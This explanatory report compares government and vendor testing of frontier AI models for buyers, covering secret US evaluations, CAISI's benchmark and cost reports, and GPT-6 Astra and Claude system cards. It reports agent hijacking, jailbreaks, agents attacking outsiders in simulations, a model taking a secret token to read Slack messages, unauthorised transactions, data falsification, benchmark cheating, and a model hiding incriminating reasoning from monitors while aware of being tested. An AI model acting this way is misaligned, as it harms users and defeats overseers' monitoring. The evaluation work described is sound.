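The NSA's deputy director would not even say which companies had joined, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A buyer therefore can't tell whether its vendor takes part, let alone how a particular model did. Some vendors have disclosed their own dealings with the government, though. Google said in July, for instance, that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

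On September 1 the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process (Protect Democracy (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages with nearly all the useful parts blacked out. According to the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, the pages revealed little more than the involvement of Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

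The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that it has done so since. The lawsuit may eventually force the release of more of the text, but that would give the public rules and procedures, not results for individual models.

### Who tests first

The secrecy in Washington would matter less to buyers if UK AISI could always test the same models and publish its findings. That became doubtful on September 24, 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both accounts and traces the request to the Office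 of the National Cyber Director.

The stated aim was to secure American systems before foreign partners got the models, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

American agencies can test a model first and still leave the British institute time before launch, for example by finishing two weeks ahead. If they finish the day before, the institute will be testing a product that customers already have. The institute got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access.

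The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had already reversed the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the report. Neither the two companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately responded to Reuters. UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch, which fits the Telegraph's account but doesn't show whether American agencies still get access first.

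Some people in Britain want the law to guarantee access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on July 8 that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. Narayan also defended the voluntary system, pointing out that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the government had not committed to compulsory testing.

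The dispute over Mythos 5.1 came after that evidence and weakens it, because voluntary access can end at another government's request. A law could require vendors to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. Its drafters would have to decide whether the law covers only the model or also the agent built on it, with its tools, passwords and network access. They would also have to decide whether the institute must publish its findings, since without that duty buyers might know no more than they do now.

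### The argument over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on which systems a model can break into, and with which tools, would save an attacker a lot of trial and error. It might also expose an unpatched flaw in someone else's software. Publishing the test tasks would spoil them, because vendors could train on them, deliberately or by accident. If the threshold for a covered model were public, a vendor that wanted to avoid scrutiny could keep its model just below it.

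Testers may learn vendors' secrets, such as a model's design, its training data or plans for an unannounced product. The order therefore promises to protect confidentiality and intellectual property. This matters because the system is voluntary, and a vendor that expects leaks can decline testing. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government collection of sensitive model details could itself attract attackers.

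Those reasons are much stronger for test tasks and working attacks than for a short statement of which version an agency tested, when, and how capable the agency found it to be. UK AISI publishes this kind of information about some of the world's most capable hacking models. Knowing how a company applies to join the American framework also seems unlikely to help an attacker.

Critics object to the secrecy for several reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria, arguing that companies and the public needed clear rules instead of changing instructions. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's case, warned that secrecy invites corruption and allows avoidable mistakes.

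Publication matters most to a buyer because it lets outsiders find mistakes. An agency may set its threshold badly, use a weak scaffold or miss a model that cheats. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and outsiders could discuss the problem because the institute disclosed it. If the NSA makes a similar error in a classified test, few people will be able to notice.

Secrecy also deprives buyers of a shared baseline. The Associated Press drew a comparison with cars in its November report. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the data, so a family can compare two cars on the same test. A company choosing between two American models has no similar data from CAISI. It has two system cards, which may report results from different tasks and different amounts of elicitation.

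In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes a partial remedy. Liu objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard for a covered frontier model and to decide which models meet it, and would bring in federally funded research centres as separate assessors. Candidates include MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the vendors they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

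This would add time and cost to a process that may last only 30 days. Liu thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. But the NSA, whose work the assessors would be checking, belongs to the same department, so they would be less independent of it than of the vendors.

Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A regional bank or a water company could then find out whether it qualifies for early access. Most other buyers could have more confidence in the classified process, but they still wouldn't see its results.

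### What silence means

Buyers will often find no government report on a model. The government may never have had access to the model. Or it may have tested the model and found no serious problem, found one that the vendor then fixed, or found one that nobody has fixed. Whether the lack of a report is reassuring depends on how the government and the vendor decide what to publish.

Suppose that 12 models are on sale and a government centre has tested eight of them, four of which have a serious weakness. The table shows what the absence of a published finding could mean under each of three possible publication policies.

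| Policy (invented) | Published reports | Unreported: tested, no serious weakness | Unreported: tested, serious weakness | Unreported: never tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good news | 3 good, 1 bad | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mostly warnings | 1 good, 3 bad | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Publish nothing | None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When mostly good news is published, three-quarters of the published reports are favourable, although half of the tested models have a serious weakness. Three out of four tested models without a report are weak, so a missing report is a bad sign. When the centre mostly publishes warnings, a missing report is mildly reassuring. When it publishes nothing, a missing report is uninformative. In all three cases, the government has never tested four of the unreported models.

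A real buyer doesn't know the policy or how many models were tested. For American models, CAISI's present practice is close to the last row. But vendors can still mention favourable comments from officials, as Anthropic did, and have less reason to mention bad ones, so what the public hears may be closer to the first row. UK AISI is willing to publish embarrassing results, which makes such selection less likely in Britain, but it may not publish a post about every model.

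Guessing why findings are missing can mislead buyers, as Mythos 5.1 shows. In late September, a buyer would have found no British pre-release findings on it because the institute hadn't had access to the model. Without knowing that, the buyer might have suspected that something was wrong. When the institute later tested Mythos 5.1 in simulations, the model attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 had.

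The covered frontier model label is also hard to interpret. A model may lack it because it scored below the threshold, because its vendor stayed out of the programme, or because the government hasn't announced the designation. The label reflects only hacking ability, so it doesn't make a model a bad purchase.

A vendor knows whether it gave a government body a model to test, and often knows what the testers told it. A buyer can ask the vendor which body tested the product, which version it tested, whether the safeguards were on and what changed afterwards. A clear answer backed by documents is useful, but a refusal is harder to interpret because a confidentiality agreement might prevent the vendor from sharing even favorable findings.

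## Government comparisons of models already on the market

A government can test an open-weight model without asking the vendor, because anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI has published detailed reports on several of them since September 2025, and it kept publishing after officials told it in June 2026 to pause its public reports. The reports also include scores for American models for comparison, so they can help buyers who aren't considering a Chinese model.

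Comparing American and Chinese models is part of CAISI's job. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first report, says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of China's frontier models. In the same announcement, the commerce secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American vendors to win, so buyers have good reason to look closely at its methods. It publishes enough detail for them to do so.

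Test results also stay relevant for longer when a model has open weights. UK AISI noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that the customer hosts. A buyer who downloads the version CAISI tested will still have it in a year, although the buyer may run it with different prompts and tools.

### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

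In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026) gives results on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) across five domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
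| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
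| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All domains | Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

Two of the nine benchmarks are held out, meaning the public cannot see the tasks. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the other, a set of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen.

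CAISI committed to the overall set of benchmarks in advance. Otherwise, a tester could run twenty tests and publish only the nine on which a rival did badly.

CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. A setup mistake could have lowered the model's scores, so CAISI repeated a test DeepSeek had run, GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced the published result. This is good evidence that the model was running properly. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, so the check is weaker evidence about the software and hacking tests, where V4 worked as an agent inside a scaffold that CAISI chose.

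DeepSeek reported that V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both results can be accurate, because they come from different benchmarks, and vendors choose which ones to report. Even in CAISI's table, V4 matches or beats Opus 4.6 on most of the science and mathematics tests, but it falls well behind on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. A maths-tutoring company and a bank that wants its old software rewritten could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from these results.

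### How CAISI turns the results into one score

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. Under the version it uses, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the ability equals the difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, in this case from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones.

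The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI rescales the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. In May, CAISI described the odds of solving a task as tripling with every 200 points, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4's odds on any given task. CAISI later described the same kind of scale as a factor of 10 for every 400 points, which would make it about 14 times. The May figure is presumably rounded.

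This does not mean that GPT-5.5 solves 12.5 times as many tasks. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. On an easy task, DeepSeek might succeed 90% of the time and GPT-5.5 99%, and on a hard one, DeepSeek 10% and GPT-5.5 58%. In a benchmark split equally between such easy and hard tasks, DeepSeek would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%. Mixing easy and hard tasks is partly why the gaps in the table look smaller than the overall score implies.

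DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini are much closer, with a difference of 51 points, or about 1.3 times the odds. The stated 95% uncertainties are ±28 and ±46. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is √(28² + 46²), or about ±54, so the difference falls just short of statistical significance at the 95% level. However, the models took mostly the same tests, so their errors may not be independent, and a slightly different calculation could make the difference significant.

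A single score also doesn't show how its parts were weighted. CAISI weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. In the table, the abstract puzzles make up a whole domain, so they count as much as all three mathematics tests together. Equal weighting is a reasonable default for comparing countries, but few buyers need the five domains equally. A buyer would do better to look at the row closest to its own work.

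A buyer can use the "eight months" figure to see when American models reached V4's score, but not to judge whether V4 is good enough. A company that was happy with GPT-5 for sorting invoices might be just as happy with V4, if the evaluation tested the abilities that job requires.

### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders cannot check private benchmarks. PortBench could contain faulty tasks, or happen to suit the way American models write code, and DeepSeek would have no way to show it. Readers also have to trust CAISI when it says it chose the suite in advance. These concerns are more serious because CAISI's job includes comparing American AI with that of rivals.

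CAISI uses held-out tests to guard against contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by only 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but by 34 on PortBench. You would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained on the public tasks, or on many similar ones, but also if PortBench required a skill that V4 lacks, so it doesn't prove contamination.

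V4 lags on other benchmarks besides PortBench, including the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles and CTF-Archive, which CAISI built from a university's hacking challenges and describes as public. V4's 32% on CTF-Archive is an estimate from part of the benchmark. UK AISI also found a lag, though a shorter one, when it ran its own hacking tasks. V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

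### What the model costs to use

CAISI also compared the cost of solving a task. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small chunks of text by which vendors charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI left out PortBench because the cost method couldn't handle its scoring, and the abstract puzzles because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems.

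These are the vendors' prices that CAISI used, in dollars per million tokens:

| | New input | Repeated (cached) input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

Which model is cheaper depends on the task. If both models used the same number of tokens, summarizing a 20,000-token contract in 1,000 tokens would cost about 3.8 cents with V4 and about 2 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that rereads its notes many times might use a million cached tokens and write 20,000, which would cost about 8 cents with V4 and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. In practice, one model may use many more reasoning tokens than the other, which is why CAISI measured the cost of whole tasks.

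The cost comparison counts only tasks that both models solve. Each solves about a third of the hacking benchmark, so the comparison leaves out at least two-thirds of the tasks and the cost of the failed attempts at them, which a buyer would also have to pay. The figures also exclude hardware and staff time, including the time needed to catch failures. A company that won't send its data to DeepSeek can't count on DeepSeek's prices, because it will have to pay another host or run the model on its own chips.

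The choice of reference model matters even more. CAISI excluded expensive models, so it could not have found that V4 costs a small fraction of what an American flagship does. UK AISI compared V4 with one such flagship, Opus 4.5, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4, which cost 28 cents. A buyer now paying for a flagship model could save far more by switching to V4 than CAISI's figures suggest, provided V4 can do the work.

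CAISI's rule may also have favoured DeepSeek by excluding American models that did badly on public benchmarks. CAISI found that V4 looks better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's own suite, so the rule might have excluded a cheap American model that would have matched V4 on the private tests.

Cost findings also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, citing one American model that was 35% cheaper on average across 13 benchmarks. Seven months later, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 was usually the cheaper model.

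### The 2025 findings on security

CAISI's September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It included tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

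DeepSeek's R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That finding could matter much more to a newspaper or a school than to a factory that uses a model to write stock-control software.

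These models are now well out of date, and the V4 report covered only capability and cost. A buyer considering V4 therefore has no current CAISI figure for hijacking and would have to test for it. CAISI also evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

### GLM-5.2 and the return of security testing

The most useful report for buyers is probably CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the model on June 16, 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

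Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in the May report. DeepSeek V4 scored 44%, but each result has an error of about 5 points, so the difference is no reason to prefer it to GLM-5.2. Every model in the comparison scored at least 95% on the mathematics tests, so those tests don't help buyers choose between them.

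CAISI took some care to get good results from GLM-5.2. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores fell by 5–10% without it. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. But CAISI ran the model on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's online service might perform differently, especially on security and safeguards.

For the hijacking test, GLM-5.2 worked as an office assistant with invented emails, calendars and documents. CAISI used 31 publicly known attacks, four malicious goals and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of goal and hiding place, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of examples, as a competent attacker would, and then measured that attack's success on another set. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

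The testers then used software that invents new attacks and adapts them to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious goal and one place to hide the attack. The result is encouraging for a company that wants a self-hosted email assistant, but the company should still try attacks on its own system, particularly if the assistant can send money or delete files.

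The safeguards were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on 10 exploit-building tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

Anyone who hosts GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI's results show only how easy the model is to misuse by prompting. A hospital using it internally may not worry much about staff misusing it this way, but a company that puts it in a public chatbot will need its own filters, because CAISI tested the model without any added filters.

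CAISI tested the capabilities of the American models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. It switched the safeguards on for the security and safeguard tests.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next two reports were mainly about hacking. The first, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on July 23, one week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before it was due to release the weights. The testers could run only some tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

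One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for each stage of turning a vulnerability into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41.

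CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on the same benchmark, with an error of about 1 point. The difference probably comes from a change in the set-up. Buyers should be wary of comparing scores from different reports when the gap is only a few points.

The testers also ran Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, in April. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

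Kimi's overall hacking score has a wider margin of error than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The report gives no evidence on Kimi's accuracy, cost or resistance to hijacking.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in the company's own tests, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company ran the benchmark in three revisions and credited the model with every stage it reached in any of them. This can produce a higher score than a single attempt.

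CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking in an assessment published on September 17, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

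Open-weight models are still several months behind the best closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's study for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. UK AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

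Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, so buyers have reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. The GLM-5.3 result is plausible, though, because GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks.

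## What vendors test and report themselves

For most American models, the most detailed public account of testing is the vendor's system card, which the vendor usually publishes on launch day and may revise later. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but the September card is a useful example to examine because it gives the conditions of most tests and includes several results unfavorable to the model.

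### Inside the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI ran many of the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the model alone, without the filters and monitoring that surround the commercial product. Other tests used a setup closer to what customers get. The table shows a selection of results, with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison. Higher scores are better in the first row and worse in all the others.

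| Test | Who ran it | Configuration | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions from clinicians' work) | OpenAI | Score adjusted for answer length | 64.7 | 60.5 |
| Hidden instructions, 15 attempts per scenario | Gray Swan | Astra with safeguards on | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Working around a warning or a blocked page | OpenAI | No system safeguards, maximum effort | 19% | 64% |
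| Attacking a decoy during a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | No cyber safeguards, maximum effort | 0% | 55.4% |
| Unintended harm in office tasks | OpenAI | Model told when to ask for approval | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal coding set-up, simulated tools | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research job | Apollo Research | Near-final version of Astra | 0.17% | 36% |

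OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench. But according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the model sold at launch blocked requests to create exploits and allowed only defensive security work, such as secure code review. Ordinary customers therefore couldn't use the ability ExploitBench measured.

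OpenAI's adjustment for answer length lowered Astra's HealthBench score from 68.2 to 64.7. Long answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters. A hospital that compared the adjusted score with another vendor's unadjusted score would be off by 3.5 points, almost as much as Astra's 4.2-point improvement over Sol.

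OpenAI tested jailbreaks without the classifiers that protect the commercial product, so those results cover only the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's automated tests of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for Sol. The outside firm Gray Swan used attacks selected from its own competitions and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, so retries explain only part of the difference, and Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist. A company whose assistant reads email from strangers should give more weight to the 8.5% figure, because attackers can try again.

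The office tests covered messaging, browsing and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, but every task had a safe solution. Astra made unauthorised transactions 4.3% of the time and leaked data 4.5% of the time, even with the default customer rules on asking for approval. These results show which permissions a buyer should restrict first, but they are not estimates of failure rates in normal use.

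OpenAI's largest test of behaviour used 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. For each task, testers kept the earlier conversation and had Astra and Sol each produce the final turn, while another language model simulated the tools. A monitor then graded each model's actions on a scale from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, Astra was looking into duplicate notifications when it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

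Astra had 34 actions at grade 3 and Sol had 73. At Astra's rate, a firm that gave an agent 10,000 tasks a day would see about six such actions a day, although OpenAI cautions that its internal work differs from its customers' work. The comparison may also overstate the improvement, because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI found that Astra writes down less of its reasoning and more often leaves out incriminating details, so the monitor may have missed some of its misbehaviour.

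OpenAI discloses this loss of visibility. When testers told the models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model that can control its reasoning this well could also mislead a monitor. Vendors don't have to publish such findings, and a card that includes some deserves more trust than one with only good news.

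UK AISI and Apollo Research also contributed results. UK AISI reported that Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 simulated hacking challenges when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo had access to the model for three days and could read its reasoning for two of them. In about half of Apollo's samples at the highest effort setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

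### Anthropic's version

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, again as one model with two sets of safeguards, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their system card starts with training and the company's danger thresholds, then covers hacking, safeguards, agent safety and alignment.

In one of Anthropic's biology tests, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5 (results quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise resembles government uplift studies, except that the time saved is an estimate and apparently no comparison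 group worked without the model.

Anthropic gives buyers a convenient table of rival models' scores for ordinary abilities, and the notes to its *Claude Fable 5.2* are as important as the numbers. Anthropic tested its general models with safeguards on unless marked otherwise, but the best hacking scores are from Mythos 5.2, which organisations must apply to use. On one hacking test, CyScenarioBench, different companies' models worked on different tasks. A security team that bought Fable 5.2 because of the Mythos score would find many of its requests going to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

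Anthropic's table also includes tests that Fable 5.2 did not win. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. On another office-work test, Fable came first when graders used a marking scheme, but Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 came first on Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons of outputs. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

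The two vendors' safety figures are hard to compare because each wrote many of its own tests. For example, Astra's figure in the office tasks is 3.0%, but there is no figure for Fable 5.2 on the same tasks. Both cards are much better evidence that a model improved on its predecessor than that it is safer than a competitor.

### Who designs a test and who runs it

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed it, and neither sells any of the models compared here. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

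Because outsiders wrote the test, Anthropic could not fill it with projects that suited Fable, which makes the result more useful than a score on Anthropic's own test. But whoever runs the index still chooses each model's tools, effort setting and time limit. Anthropic's staff know how to get good work out of Fable and have little reason to spend much time tuning a rival's set-up. If someone else tested the rival, the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

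For example, Anthropic labels Fable's 41.3% "high effort", while most scores in its table use the maximum effort setting. More effort doesn't always help. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 included a correction saying the model had done best on a simulated vending business at high effort, not maximum. A vendor that tries several settings and publishes the best result gives its model several chances at a high score.

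Still, Fable's score was almost double Astra's, and a difference in settings seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. A buyer can reasonably conclude that Fable 5.2 was better at this kind of project in November 2026. But it failed on nearly 59% of the projects, so a design agency would still need people to check all its work.

Changing an outside test can also change what it measures. OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and added decoys that the model was not supposed to attack. This turned the academics' hacking problems into a test, designed by OpenAI, of whether the model avoids forbidden targets. A buyer should therefore ask who wrote the tasks, who ran the model and who graded the output behind any score.

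### What only the vendor can see

Vendors have information that no government or outside laboratory can get without their help, such as what data they used to train a model. OpenAI's card describes this data in a few sentences, as coming from varied sources and filtered partly to reduce personal information. A bank worried that a benchmark's answers had leaked into the training data would learn little from this description.

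Vendors also have access to versions of a model from partway through training. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. That timing is a clue to the cause, but an outsider testing only the finished model would have found the control without learning when it developed.

Access to a model's raw reasoning is another advantage. Apollo had it for Astra but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. Usage logs may be even more valuable. OpenAI built its tests of factual errors from conversations users had flagged as wrong, and it could not have replayed employees' coding work without stored conversations.

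A vendor can use a model internally for weeks before anyone outside knows it exists, and a forecast about the next model may depend on results that the company considers a trade secret. Outsiders can judge how well a system card documents its tests, but their reviews can't replace the missing data. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on transparency and verifiability. (This CAISS is a research centre in Norway, not the US government's testing centre.)

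### What weakens the evidence

A vendor can choose benchmarks on which its model does well, even if every score it publishes is accurate. Benchmark choice is probably part of the reason DeepSeek placed V4 Pro about six months closer to the frontier than CAISI did.

A vendor wants a high score on a coding benchmark and will work hard to get it, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as weapons knowledge, makes the release easier, so its team has less reason to keep trying new prompts. Weak elicitation on such a test makes a model look safe. In Anthropic's biology exercise, the teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools, so the results may understate what the model could do with better software.

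Vendors also decide when to stop using a test. OpenAI dropped two older tests of hidden instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. That is sensible, since a test that every model passes provides little information, but buyers can no longer use those tests to compare new models with earlier ones. If a vendor plans a test and then abandons it, a reader of the card usually won't find out.

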